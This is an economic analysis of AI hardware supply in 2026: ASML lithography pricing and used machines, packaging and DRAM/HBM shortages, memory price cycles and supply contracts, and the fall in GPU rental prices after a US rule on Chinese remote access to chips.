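The dispute matters a lot to TSMC and ASML, but very little to anyone renting an accelerator. If a €240 million machine makes 1.14 million exposures a year for ten years, each exposure costs about €21, ignoring interest and maintenance. An accelerator and its share of the supporting chips need about three exposures, which cost roughly €66. A 25% increase in the machine's price adds about €16 to the cost of a system that sells for $60,000 or more. Even if the true cost is several times higher, the effect on the break-even rent is far below one cent an hour.

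ASML's gross margin was 57.5% in the third quarter of 2026, well below Nvidia's 74.8%, even though Nvidia has competitors and ASML has none in EUV. ASML may have undercharged in the past because a few customers provide most of its sales, and it needs them to adopt each new generation of machines and build factories around it. Price increases also take several years to take effect, so ASML could miss much of the shortage.

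### Which used machines change hands

ASML sells used machines as well as new ones. It sold 12 used machines in the first quarter of 2026 and 5 in the second, when it sold 86 new ones. ASML (2025) reported 9 in the second quarter of 2025 and 6 in the third, which heise's *Lithography systems* describes as refurbished. The numbers vary so much from quarter to quarter that the drop from 12 to 5 doesn't show that used machines were running out.

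ASML's quarterly results don't list the models or their individual prices, but the used machines are probably DUV. DUV machines remain useful for decades because chips for cars, sensors and power supplies don't need the smallest features. ASML refurbishes some older models, and independent dealers buy and sell equipment from factories that close or modernise. Buyers can often find spare parts and engineers who know the machines.

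A used EUV machine should be much more valuable, but a sale would be harder to arrange. The NXE:3600D is specified to process about 160 wafers an hour. If a new NXE:3800F costs €271 million, a used 3600D with the same remaining life would match its cost per wafer at about €167 million. Its age and the cost of moving it would lower that price, while immediate availability would raise it.

The owner also has to be willing to give up production. In 2026 most chipmakers with EUV machines were trying to get more of them. Moving a machine would put it out of use for months. If a D normally ran at half its specified speed, a six-month stop would lose about 350,000 exposures. A sale would therefore reduce the world's total output at first. Selling makes most sense when the owner can't use the machine, perhaps because its factory is late or it has lost a large customer.

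Export controls exclude some of the buyers who would probably pay the most. The Dutch government requires a licence to export EUV machines and has blocked sales to China. Second-hand machines need a licence too, so an owner can't avoid the restriction by selling privately. According to heise, the United States was also pressing for tighter controls, which adds to the risk for anyone buying DUV machines to resell in China.

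Buyers outside China need ASML's help to move and install a used EUV machine. The machine fills dozens of shipping containers, and engineers must take it apart, then realign its optics and restore its performance in the new factory. ASML supplies the specialised parts, software and much of the labour. If it refused to support a transfer, or gave priority to installing new machines, the used one could be worth little to its new owner. ASML may sometimes have reason to help, since it would earn service revenue and could later sell a newer model to the previous owner.

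A used EUV machine also has few possible buyers. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel account for most EUV demand. Each uses its own production process, so a new owner must test the machine with that process before selling chips made on it. An auction with two or three qualified bidders may produce a low price even during a shortage, especially if the seller needs cash.

### Buying a delivery slot to resell

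Given requests for 2029 and 2030, an investor might be able to order machines early and sell its place in the queue, as EMPower did with its gas-plant contract. A 20% deposit on a €240 million machine would be €48 million. If a chipmaker later paid a €72 million premium to take over the order, the investor would get its deposit back and make a 150% profit on it.

But the investor has no factory, so it can't use the machine if no chipmaker wants it. It also couldn't easily find a buyer that ASML had overlooked, because ASML already discusses future needs with all the chipmakers. A broker can help developers of gas plants because they are numerous and may not know which competitors have equipment to spare. With EUV machines, ASML can offer a cancelled slot to the next customer and keep any premium itself.

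ASML could also refuse to sell to a buyer without a factory, or refuse to let that buyer transfer its order to another company. A swap between two chipmakers would be more practical. If one chipmaker's factory was delayed and the other's was finished, ASML could switch their delivery dates, and the company that got its machine sooner could compensate the other.

Resale also doesn't increase the number of machines. An investor who wanted more machines built would have to persuade ASML and its suppliers to expand, perhaps by promising to cover some of their losses if demand fell.

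### Why a supplier waits when expansion looks profitable

A factory for specialised equipment is hard to sell or convert to another use, so a company that builds one and then loses its customers can't get most of its money back. If the company waits, it can find out whether demand will last before it builds. Economists call the ability to wait a real option. Building now gives up that option, so the expected profit has to be large enough to make up for losing it.

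Suppose a supplier can build a factory for €1 billion. In its first year the factory would earn €150 million. After that, demand either stays strong, in which case the later profits are worth €1.7 billion, or falls, in which case they are worth €300 million. Both amounts are values one year from now, and the supplier discounts money by 10% a year. With an even chance of each outcome, the value of building immediately is:

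(150 + 0.5 × 1,700 + 0.5 × 300) / 1.1 − 1,000 = €45 million

This is a profit, so a simple break-even test would tell the supplier to build. But it could instead wait a year and build only if demand stayed strong. It would lose the first year's €150 million, but it would also avoid a bad investment:

0.5 × (1,700 − 1,000) / 1.1 = €318 million

Waiting is worth seven times as much. The table repeats the calculation with other probabilities.

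| Chance that demand stays strong | Value of building now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €45m | €318m |
| 70% | €300m | €445m |
| 90% | €555m | €573m |
| 95% | €618m | €605m |

The factory breaks even at about a 46% chance of strong demand, but the supplier does better by waiting unless the chance is above 93%. A supplier can therefore believe that the boom will probably continue and still be right not to build.

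A customer can change the supplier's decision by taking on some of the risk. In the 50% case, a promise to pay the supplier €600 million if demand falls, and nothing if it stays strong, would make building now as valuable as waiting. A vague expression of interest in machines for 2030 has no such effect, because the customer can drop it if demand falls.

The example assumes that a supplier that waits loses only one year's profit, but if a competitor builds first, the supplier may lose the customer for good. ASML has no EUV competitor, so many of the orders it can't fill in 2027 will still be there in 2028, and it has less reason to hurry than a turbine manufacturer does. Its suppliers are in a similar position, and Zeiss also has no other buyer for its EUV mirrors if ASML's orders fall.

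ASML's behaviour only partly fits this argument. Dassen said the company was preparing for 110 machines in 2028 without waiting for orders to cover them all. But both 30% increases use its existing cleanrooms, as *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) also reports. ASML can cut back on extra staff and parts much more easily than it can recover the cost of a new building. The argument applies more strongly to expansion beyond 110 machines, if ASML runs out of space and has to build.

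## Memory and chip packaging: how supply catches up

ASML's machines limit how fast chip output can grow over several years, but since 2023 shortages of packaging and memory have held back accelerator production more directly. TSMC increased its packaging capacity roughly ninefold in three years, while output of DRAM, the memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM, grows by only about a quarter a year.

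### Why one missing part stops an accelerator

DRAM is the working memory in phones, computers and servers. Stacking it vertically gives better performance for less power (S&P Global, 2026). A stack of HBM4, the newest generation of this stacked memory, has 2,048 data connections, far more than an ordinary circuit board can carry. TSMC therefore places the stacks and the logic dies side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring, and mounts the interposer on a base that connects to the server. TSMC calls this process chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS.

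The scarcest input determines how many accelerators TSMC can finish. Suppose that in one month it has enough logic dies for 900,000 accelerators, enough packaging capacity for 850,000, and enough HBM for 700,000. It can finish only 700,000, and more packaging capacity would not raise that number.

### Packaging grew ninefold and is still short

In 2023 CoWoS was the main limit on Nvidia's output. The table gives TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity at the end of each year. The first three rows are analysts' rough estimates. The figures for 2026 and 2028 come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), and the 2027 figure is market talk that Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*.

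| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | About 15,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 75,000–80,000 |
| 2026 | About 130,000 |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 |
| 2028 | About 260,000 |

TSMC could expand packaging capacity quickly because packaging is much less demanding than making the chips. The wires on an interposer are far wider than the finest details on a logic die, so older lithography machines can print them. Chen reports lead times of seven to nine months for packaging tools, compared with well over a year for an EUV machine ordered in 2026. TSMC also saved construction time by buying a disused display factory in Tainan in 2024 and converting it.

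Even so, demand has kept up with the new capacity. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight", while outside packaging companies were expanding (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). CoWoS was still in short supply in September, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of TSMC's advanced capacity (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

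Packages are also getting bigger, so the number of finished accelerators grows more slowly than the number of wafers. On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, Wei said the company was mass-producing packages five times the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and developing versions nine and fourteen times that area. One exposure covers 858 square millimetres, so a standard wafer has room for at most 16 packages of the current size or 5 of the largest. Each larger package can do more computing, but a customer that wants a certain number of accelerators will need more wafers as packages get bigger.

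### Why memory takes longer

Memory makers used to get much of their output growth by fitting more bits on each wafer. SK Hynix says this is becoming harder, and that HBM needs more production steps and equipment than ordinary memory. To raise output, memory makers therefore increasingly need more cleanroom, the filtered factory space where they make chips.

The next table lists the main DRAM projects. Decision dates come from company announcements or press reports. Micron's output dates come from its September earnings call and Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). SK Hynix's come mainly from 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026), an account of its October call. TrendForce reports that SK Hynix was already adding capacity at its M15X factory in October 2025 and expects the factory to be full by the end of 2026. The other full-output dates are estimates that allow a year after first output, which may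 be too short for larger sites.

| Factory | Decision | First output | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju | April 2024 | Early 2026 | End of 2026 |
| SK Hynix Yongin, first factory | July 2024 | 2027 | About 2028 |
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | November 2025 | 2028 | About 2029 |
| Micron Tongluo, Taiwan | January 2026 | Mid-2027 | About mid-2028 |
| Micron ID1, Idaho | September 2022 | Mid-2027 | About mid-2028 |
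| Micron ID2, Idaho | June 2025 | Late 2028 | About late 2029 |
| Micron Hiroshima expansion | Late 2025 | Late 2028 | About late 2029 |
| Micron New York | October 2022 | 2030 | About 2031 |

Tongluo should ship memory about 18 months after Micron decided to buy it, because the building already existed. ID1, which had to be built, will have taken nearly five years. This suggests that much of packaging's speed comes from having a cleanroom available. Memory makers can expand almost as fast when they find an existing cleanroom to buy, but few are for sale.

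Much higher prices have barely changed the schedule for new buildings. In September 2025, Micron expected ID1's first wafers in the second half of 2027. A year later, after memory prices had multiplied, it expected them in the middle of 2027.

The memory makers aren't short of money. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that SK Hynix earned an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. The company plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in all of 2026 and to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders. Lower interest rates would do little to make such a company expand faster.

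### How HBM makes ordinary memory dearer

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers. Micron has said that a gigabit of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabit of DDR5, and that the ratio will rise. HBM takes more area partly because its dies need space for vertical connections and because one bad layer can ruin a stack.

Suppose the industry uses 20 of its 100 wafers for HBM and 80 for ordinary memory. If it moves 10 wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, HBM output rises by half and ordinary output falls by 12.5%. If the elasticity of demand for ordinary memory is −0.5, its price is multiplied by (80/70)², a 31% increase, even though the industry still produces 100 wafers.

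Contract prices for ordinary DRAM have risen far more than that. The first two rows below use TrendForce estimates from early 2026, and the next two come from 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026).

| Quarter | Rise from previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 45–50% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 90–95% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 80% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About 40% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10–20% |

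EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a forecast that DRAM prices will rise 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter of 2026. Samsung reportedly raised its own prices by about 20%, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026). With these increases, ordinary DRAM is about eight times as expensive as in the third quarter of 2025.

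Memory makers' average prices have risen less, partly because they also sell under older contracts. Micron's gross margin rose from 39% in the spring of 2025 to 87% in the summer of 2026. If its cost per unit had stayed the same, its average price would have risen by a factor of about 4.7.

HBM explains only part of this. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that server companies are also buying more ordinary memory to run AI agents, and manufacturers are moving capacity from phones and personal computers to servers. Phone makers have responded by making fewer phones.

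Ordinary memory has become so profitable that makers no longer have an obvious reason to use their wafers for HBM instead. Micron (2026) reported that the gross margin of its cloud unit, whose products include HBM, rose from 58% in the spring of 2025 to 83% a year later, while the margin of its phone and computer unit rose from 24% to 87%. Memory makers can now charge accelerator companies more for HBM, since they could earn as much by selling ordinary memory to other customers. Micron has agreed on most of its HBM supply for 2027 at significantly higher prices.

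### What memory adds to the cost of an accelerator

Memory made up about 45% of the production cost of a B200 in Epoch AI's breakdown, or $2,900 of $6,400. A B200 has 192 gigabytes (1,536 gigabits) of HBM, so the memory cost about $1.89 per gigabit. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes. At those prices, the same amount of memory would cost $4,600 to $8,400 and make up 57% to 71% of the production cost if nothing else changed.

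Nvidia's Rubin accelerator has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which would cost about $6,900 to $12,700. Each extra dollar per gigabit adds $2,304 to the cost of the accelerator. If Nvidia and the server manufacturer passed on only that cost, the illustrative break-even rent would rise by about 7.5 cents an hour. A rise from $1.89 to $5.50 per gigabit would add only 27 cents an hour. Expensive HBM therefore affects the number of accelerators more than the cost of running each one.

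The rest of a data centre needs memory too, including flash (NAND), which keeps data when the power is off. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and NAND would take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, with total spending growing by 50%. This would leave 9% less for everything else in 2027 than in 2026, which is hard to believe because Nvidia expects its sales to grow by about 70%. The memory share will probably be lower than 68%, either because prices rise less than TrendForce expected or because cloud companies find ways to use less memory.

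SK Hynix says some customers are already switching from 12-layer HBM stacks to 8-layer ones so they can build more accelerators from limited supplies. The same number of memory dies makes 50% more 8-layer stacks. But every stack also needs a base die, assembly and testing, so easing the shortage of memory dies could worsen a shortage of one of these.

### The cobweb cycle

When memory is expensive, every manufacturer has a reason to build new factories. These open years later, often at about the same time, and the price falls. Manufacturers then cut investment, which leaves too little capacity a few years after that. Economists call this a cobweb cycle because its path on a graph of supply and demand looks like a spider's web.

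A simple version needs two elasticities. The elasticity of demand determines this year's price for a given capacity. The elasticity of supply is the percentage change in the next round of capacity for each 1% change in today's price. Suppose capacity and price are both normally 100 and the elasticity of demand is −0.5. If too little investment leaves capacity at 83, the price rises to 144. The table shows what happens if companies choose each round of capacity as though the current price will last.

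| Round | Capacity, supply elasticity 0.3 | Price | Capacity, supply elasticity 0.7 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 83 | 144 | 83 | 144 |
| 1 | 112 | 80 | 129 | 60 |
| 2 | 94 | 114 | 70 | 204 |
| 3 | 104 | 92 | 165 | 37 |

In the first case manufacturers respond cautiously and the price moves back towards 100. In the second they respond strongly and each swing is bigger than the last. The swings shrink if the elasticity of supply is smaller than the size of the elasticity of demand, which is 0.5 here, and grow if it is larger. If the two are equal, the price alternates between 144 and 69 forever.

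Real memory factories don't disappear when prices fall, so a drop in capacity from 129 to 70 is unrealistic. Growing demand usually absorbs the excess instead. If demand at a given price grows by 25% a year, an excess of 12% lasts about six months and an excess of 29% lasts about 14 months. Manufacturers also know about the cycle and can read one another's announcements, which should make them more cautious, though each may hope that its competitors will hold back instead.

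### The last two booms and busts

DRAM sales fell from about $100 billion in 2018 to about $62 billion in 2019, recovered to about $94 billion in 2021, then fell to about $52 billion in 2023. The low points came four years apart. A cobweb cycle lasts two lags, one for the glut to arrive and another for the shortage, so a four-year cycle fits a lag of about two years between a decision and new output.

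The model explains the first bust fairly well. Manufacturers had invested heavily in 2017 and 2018, and the new supply arrived as cloud companies stopped buying so they could use up their stocks. The second bust had more to do with demand, because people had bought extra computers during the pandemic and needed fewer in 2022. A two-year lag made it harder for manufacturers to adjust, but it didn't cause the drop in sales.

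The recovery from the 2023 downturn is better evidence for the cobweb model. SK Hynix lost about 7.7 trillion won that year and cut its investment by roughly half, while Samsung reduced output and later paused work on its P5 plant. Those cuts reduced the capacity available in 2025 and 2026, when AI companies needed more memory. TrendForce's latest forecast implies DRAM sales of about $680 billion in 2026, thirteen times the 2023 figure.

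Investment is now rising, following the rise in prices. In March 2026 Micron expected to spend more than $25 billion in the fiscal year to August and over $10 billion more in the next one, according to Bloomberg's *Micron's Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). By September it planned to spend about $25 billion in the first half of the new fiscal year and more in the second.

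### Whether supply agreements weaken the cycle

Hsiao (2026) argues that long-term agreements are replacing the memory industry's boom-and-bust cycle, at least for now. SK Hynix has agreements with 14 large customers, usually for five years, covering more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Micron has signed 26 agreements and expects them to provide more than 35% of its revenue through 2030.

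Memory makers also signed long-term agreements in earlier booms, but these usually left prices open to renegotiation. Micron's new agreements are take-or-pay contracts with binding volumes, and customers that back out lose their deposits, Fortune (2026) reports. Prices follow the market each quarter, within a floor and a ceiling. Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* reports that Micron returns the deposits on a fixed schedule, mostly in the second half of the contract, so they are more like loans than prepayments for memory.

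The agreements weaken the cobweb cycle because manufacturers can base their plans on something better than today's price. A customer that has to pay for memory in 2030 has more reason to estimate its needs honestly than one that has only signed a letter of intent. In October 2025, OpenAI signed a letter of intent with SK Hynix for more than twice the world's HBM capacity, measured in wafers (The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand*, 2025).

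But a price floor also makes overbuilding less costly. Suppose half of a new factory's output has a floor at 60% of today's price, and the market price then falls to 40%. The factory earns an average of 50% of today's price, a quarter more than it would without the agreements. A manufacturer that might have waited for better evidence of demand can now afford to build. Competitors without such agreements, including the Chinese memory maker CXMT, can still respond to high market prices.

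The agreements also make prices more volatile for everyone else. Suppose supply is 10% below demand at the normal price. If all customers share the shortage, the price rises by 23% at an elasticity of −0.5. If half the supply goes to customers with fixed volumes, the others have to cut their use by 20%, and their price rises by 56%. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, expects the agreements to worsen the 2027 imbalance. The article cites the head of Team Group, which assembles memory modules and has to buy what the large customers leave.

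*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect the leading manufacturers' DRAM supply to fall by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. Yet SK Hynix expects to ship about 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter than in the third. Total supply is growing, so the forecast fall is probably in what manufacturers offer to buyers without supply agreements.

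The contracts have not yet been through a bust. Micron holds $32 billion in deposits and other financial commitments, about 21% of the roughly $150 billion that customers are still due to buy. A customer that could leave by giving up its security would save money once the market price fell more than about 21% below the contract price. Micron could sue for the rest, but several of its largest customers would want relief at the same time, and Micron would still hope to sell to them afterwards.

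The agreements may reduce bankruptcies more than they reduce gluts. Micron's costs are only 13% of its revenue, so even if its average price fell by half, it would still have a gross margin of 74%, about the same as Nvidia's. It would have little reason to close production lines, and the price could keep falling.

### When the shortage might end

Memory makers have pushed back their forecasts of when supply will catch up with demand. In October 2025 SK Hynix expected HBM to stay tight through 2027 (Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix*, 2025). A year later it expected the memory shortage to last until 2030. In December 2025 Micron expected tight conditions to continue beyond 2026. By September 2026 it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and its chief executive said he could not see when supply and demand would balance.

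SK Hynix also says it has effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029, but that includes deals it is still negotiating. It says customers want more than twice what it can supply, though that figure may include inflated requests from customers that expect rationing. TSMC also has to judge how much demand is real, and has sent its own staff to check the construction and power supply of American data centres. It has kept its 2026 capital spending at $60 billion to $64 billion and plans 13 chip and packaging factories in Taiwan over the next few years.

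Outside analysts expect prices to level off sooner. Counterpoint, another research firm, predicts stable memory prices around the middle of 2027, according to EconoTimes. TrendForce forecast in November that quarterly increases would shrink to between 0% and 5% in the second half of 2027. That would still leave ordinary DRAM 8% to 31% more expensive at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Prices can also level off while memory is still scarce, if customers stop bidding more for it.

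Demand shows some signs of weakening. TrendForce found that a few cloud companies began to cut their orders for server memory and storage in the fourth quarter of 2026, though it expects others to take the DRAM they gave up (IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平*, 2026). Investors are more worried than the companies. In late October, SK Hynix's shares were about 50% below their mid-year peak, despite record profits.

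The factory timetable makes a glut before 2028 unlikely unless demand falls. M15X will already be full, and Yongin, Tongluo and ID1 will only be starting up or expanding in 2027. The risk of a glut is greater around 2029, when P5, ID2 and the Hiroshima expansion should reach full output within about a year of one another. SK Hynix expects a shortage then, but that would require AI companies to keep increasing their spending for three more years.

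NAND prices will test the memory makers' forecasts sooner. Micron expects NAND supply to stay tight in 2027 and 2028, but TrendForce expects oversupply, with contract prices flat or down by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and falling from the second quarter (金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓*, 2026).

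## The capacity that returned to the market in November 2026

New memory factories won't add much before 2028, but the capacity available for rent can grow without new chips if tenants give up what they have reserved. The Information reported at the end of November 2026 that excess supply was testing the belief that demand for Nvidia's chips is insatiable. On 3 December it added that, according to brokers, some AI start-ups were quietly trying to offload servers. Yet a B200 cost 40% more to rent than three months earlier.

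### Rents peaked before the rule

Ornn's indexes of completed rentals had started to fall by mid-November. The late-November prices and the price declines listed below come from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). The peak prices are calculated from these figures.

| Chip | Peak | Peak price | Late November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | Mid-October | $14.30 | $10.87 | −24% |
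| B200 | 8 November | $9.95 | $9.07 | −8.8% |
| H200 | 11 November | $7.77 | $6.53 | −16% |

All three peaks came before the US Commerce Department released a rule on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips on 16 November, so the rule can't have started the decline, though the market may have expected the rule. On 3 November, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) described pressure on data centres to find other customers. The B300's peak also came at about the time CoreWeave's bonds fell and lenders became more cautious.

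### The rule of 19 November

Chinese companies couldn't import Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them in countries such as Malaysia. The American export-control agency BIS (2026) says its rule should stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American companies.

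Sellers of Nvidia's chips went further than the rule. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that they won't supply a neocloud if any of its capacity goes to Chinese firms. A neocloud with one small Chinese customer must then choose between that customer and its next delivery of chips, and it may drop a customer that the rule would have let it keep.

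It is unclear how quickly this capacity will reach other customers. Morrison Foerster says the rule took effect on 19 November, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says it takes effect after 90 days. If the delay applies to existing rentals, much of the capacity may not come back until mid-February 2027.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and returned later in the month. Neither event changed the number of accelerators available to rent.

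### SpaceX's H200s and its price cut

On 24 November SemiAnalysis told clients that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s at SpaceX. It also said SpaceX had cut its rates for small clusters of Blackwell chips, as 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) reports.

SpaceX is offering the H200s, which are still in use, from early 2027 at about $5 an hour. That is 23% below Ornn's late-November price but 10% above Ornn's price on 7 September. Anthropic may prefer newer chips. At late-November prices, a B200 was cheaper than an H200 for any job it could finish at least 1.4 times as fast. With the H200 at $5, the B200 has to be at least 1.8 times as fast to be cheaper.

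At that rate the cluster would bring in about $183 million a month. From December, once SpaceX has delivered all the contracted capacity, Anthropic will owe it $3.1 billion a month, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026). The H200s are only about 6% of that bill.

The rest of the contract could matter much more, because either side can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. An Anthropic executive told analysts that the deal would not continue past the middle of that year. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted far more capacity. At $5.27 to $11 an hour for each accelerator, $3.1 billion a month pays for roughly 390,000 to 810,000 accelerators, or 0.8 to 1.7 gigawatts.

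SpaceX cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, about what it charges Anthropic and Google. Smaller customers had been paying around $4 an hour more than the largest ones because they had few alternatives, and the cut removed that premium. SpaceX had good reason to lower its rate early, since most of its leases are short and it expects many new chips in 2027.

### How a reservation turns into supply

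A company that fears a shortage reserves more capacity than it expects to need, and for longer. It may then find that its product needs less computing, that a newer chip does the work more cheaply, or that its servers sit idle between training runs. It still owes the rent, but it can give notice if its contract allows, or otherwise look for a subtenant.

If a start-up pays $5.99 an hour for B200s and leaves them idle 30% of the time, each hour it uses effectively costs $8.56. Subletting the idle hours at $4 lowers that to $6.84, so the start-up gains even though $4 is well below its own rent. A tenant committed to its rent will therefore accept almost any price, as will an owner that has already paid for its machines.

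Companies can also release their excess reservations at the same time. If they hold 10% more capacity than they use and then release the excess, the capacity in use can grow by 10%. At the illustrative elasticity of −0.5, the price has to fall by 17% for buyers to use all of it. This can happen while AI use is still growing, because companies only have to stop fearing a shortage to release the excess.

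*Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) summarises what brokers told The Information. One well-known start-up was reselling capacity even though its main business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month, so it wasn't selling out of desperation. A broker expected more companies to rent out their machines between training runs. That capacity is available only until the next run starts, so it competes mainly with on-demand rentals.

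A company may sublet computing capacity because its own sales are weak, even when there is no broad surplus. The Information had earlier reported that Stability AI, which makes image-generation models, considered subletting servers it had leased from Amazon because few people were paying for its service. In November 2026, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* described start-ups that were finding it harder to rent enough capacity for their customers.

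### How much capacity came back

BIS did not say how much computing the rule would affect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Сизов reports that the head of the neocloud General Compute estimated that perhaps 1 gigawatt would return to the market, which he called a lot but not enough to cause an extraordinary glut. SemiAnalysis estimates only about 300 megawatts, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”* (2026). At 480 accelerators per megawatt, the estimates come to 480,000 and 144,000 accelerators.

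One gigawatt is small compared with the world's total. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that manufacturers would ship 26.4 million AI chips in 2025 and 2026 combined. At an assumed 1.2 kilowatts each, these chips need about 32 gigawatts. Nvidia alone ships enough chips to use another gigawatt every three to five weeks.

The effect on prices depends on how much of the market can absorb the capacity. The table assumes that neoclouds hold a quarter of the 32 gigawatts and that a quarter of their capacity comes up for rent within a few months. It again uses an elasticity of −0.5.

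| Capacity that absorbs the release | Size | Price change if 0.3 GW returns | Price change if 1 GW returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI capacity | 32 GW | −2% | −6% |
| All neocloud capacity | 8 GW | −7% | −21% |
| Neocloud capacity up for rent soon | 2 GW | −24% | −56% |

A release of capacity can therefore cause a sharp fall in new rental prices at first but have little effect a year later, once customers have had time to switch suppliers. The B200's rental price fell about 10% between 8 November and early December. That fits several of these cases, so we can't use it to determine which estimate of the release is right.

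Other sources are adding more capacity than the rule released. According to 华尔街见闻, SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity on short contracts without signing customers first. An Nvidia programme with neoclouds such as Firmus and GMI, probably its revenue-sharing programme, is adding more than 600 megawatts, mostly for contracts of one to three years. With the H200s and SemiAnalysis' 300 megawatts, the total is about 4 gigawatts, and the rule accounts for less than a tenth of it. SpaceX may keep much of its share to train its own models.

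The rule could affect new chips more than those already running. Сизов cites a forecast by investment-bank researchers that it could cut Nvidia's sales by up to $66 billion in 2027. That is about 9% of the sales implied by Nvidia's August forecast, when customers wanted 18% more than it could supply, so a loss of that size would remove about half of the excess demand. Short sellers, who profit if Nvidia's shares fall, link up to 20% of its data-centre revenue to China. If they are right and Nvidia lost all of that revenue, no excess demand would remain.

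### Why some prices fell and others rose

The reported price changes seem to contradict one another, partly because they cover different chips, contracts and dates.

| Price | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| B200, Ornn's index | Three months to early December | +40% |
| B200, SemiAnalysis' index | Three months to early December | +20% |
| B200 outside hyperscalers, monthly average | October to November | +10.9% |
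| B300 and GB300 contracts, SemiAnalysis | During November | −10% |
| Cheah's new B200 and B300 contracts of three to five years | Compared with October's average | −20% |
| Small Blackwell clusters at SpaceX | By 24 November | −20% to −35% |
| Some multi-year contracts, The Information | A few weeks | −30% to −40% |

The monthly average comes from EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). The last row and Cheah's contracts come from 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里* (2026). 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026) dates SemiAnalysis' contract figure to 4 December and reports that November's fall was the first monthly fall for many of the contracts.

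A monthly average can rise even when the price falls during the month. If Ornn's B200 index had risen in a straight line from $6.38 in early September to its November peak, its November average would have been about 9% above October's, despite the drop after 8 November. The 10.9% increase reported by EconoTimes is therefore consistent with prices having already started to fall.

SpaceX's price cut is more consistent with the indexes than it seems. Its old rate of about $15.25 was slightly above the B300's peak on Ornn's index, and its new rate of about $11 is close to the late-November reading. An index of completed rentals also excludes asking rates that nobody pays, so a seller can cut its price by a third without moving the index if the cut only brings it down to what others already charge. Sublets arranged through brokers may not appear in any index.

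Long contracts can also become cheaper before the spot price moves. They cover hours in 2027 and later, when customers expect more capacity, whereas the spot price depends on machines available now. But a 30% fall in two-year rates would be hard to explain this way alone. At Silicon Data's November rates, it would cut the 24-month price from $5.99 to $4.19. If the 12-month price stayed at $6.72, the implied second-year price would be only $1.67, about half the B200's illustrative break-even rent. A 10% fall would imply a more believable second-year price of $4.06. The largest reported falls therefore probably involve contracts that started well above the average, or a few sellers in a hurry.

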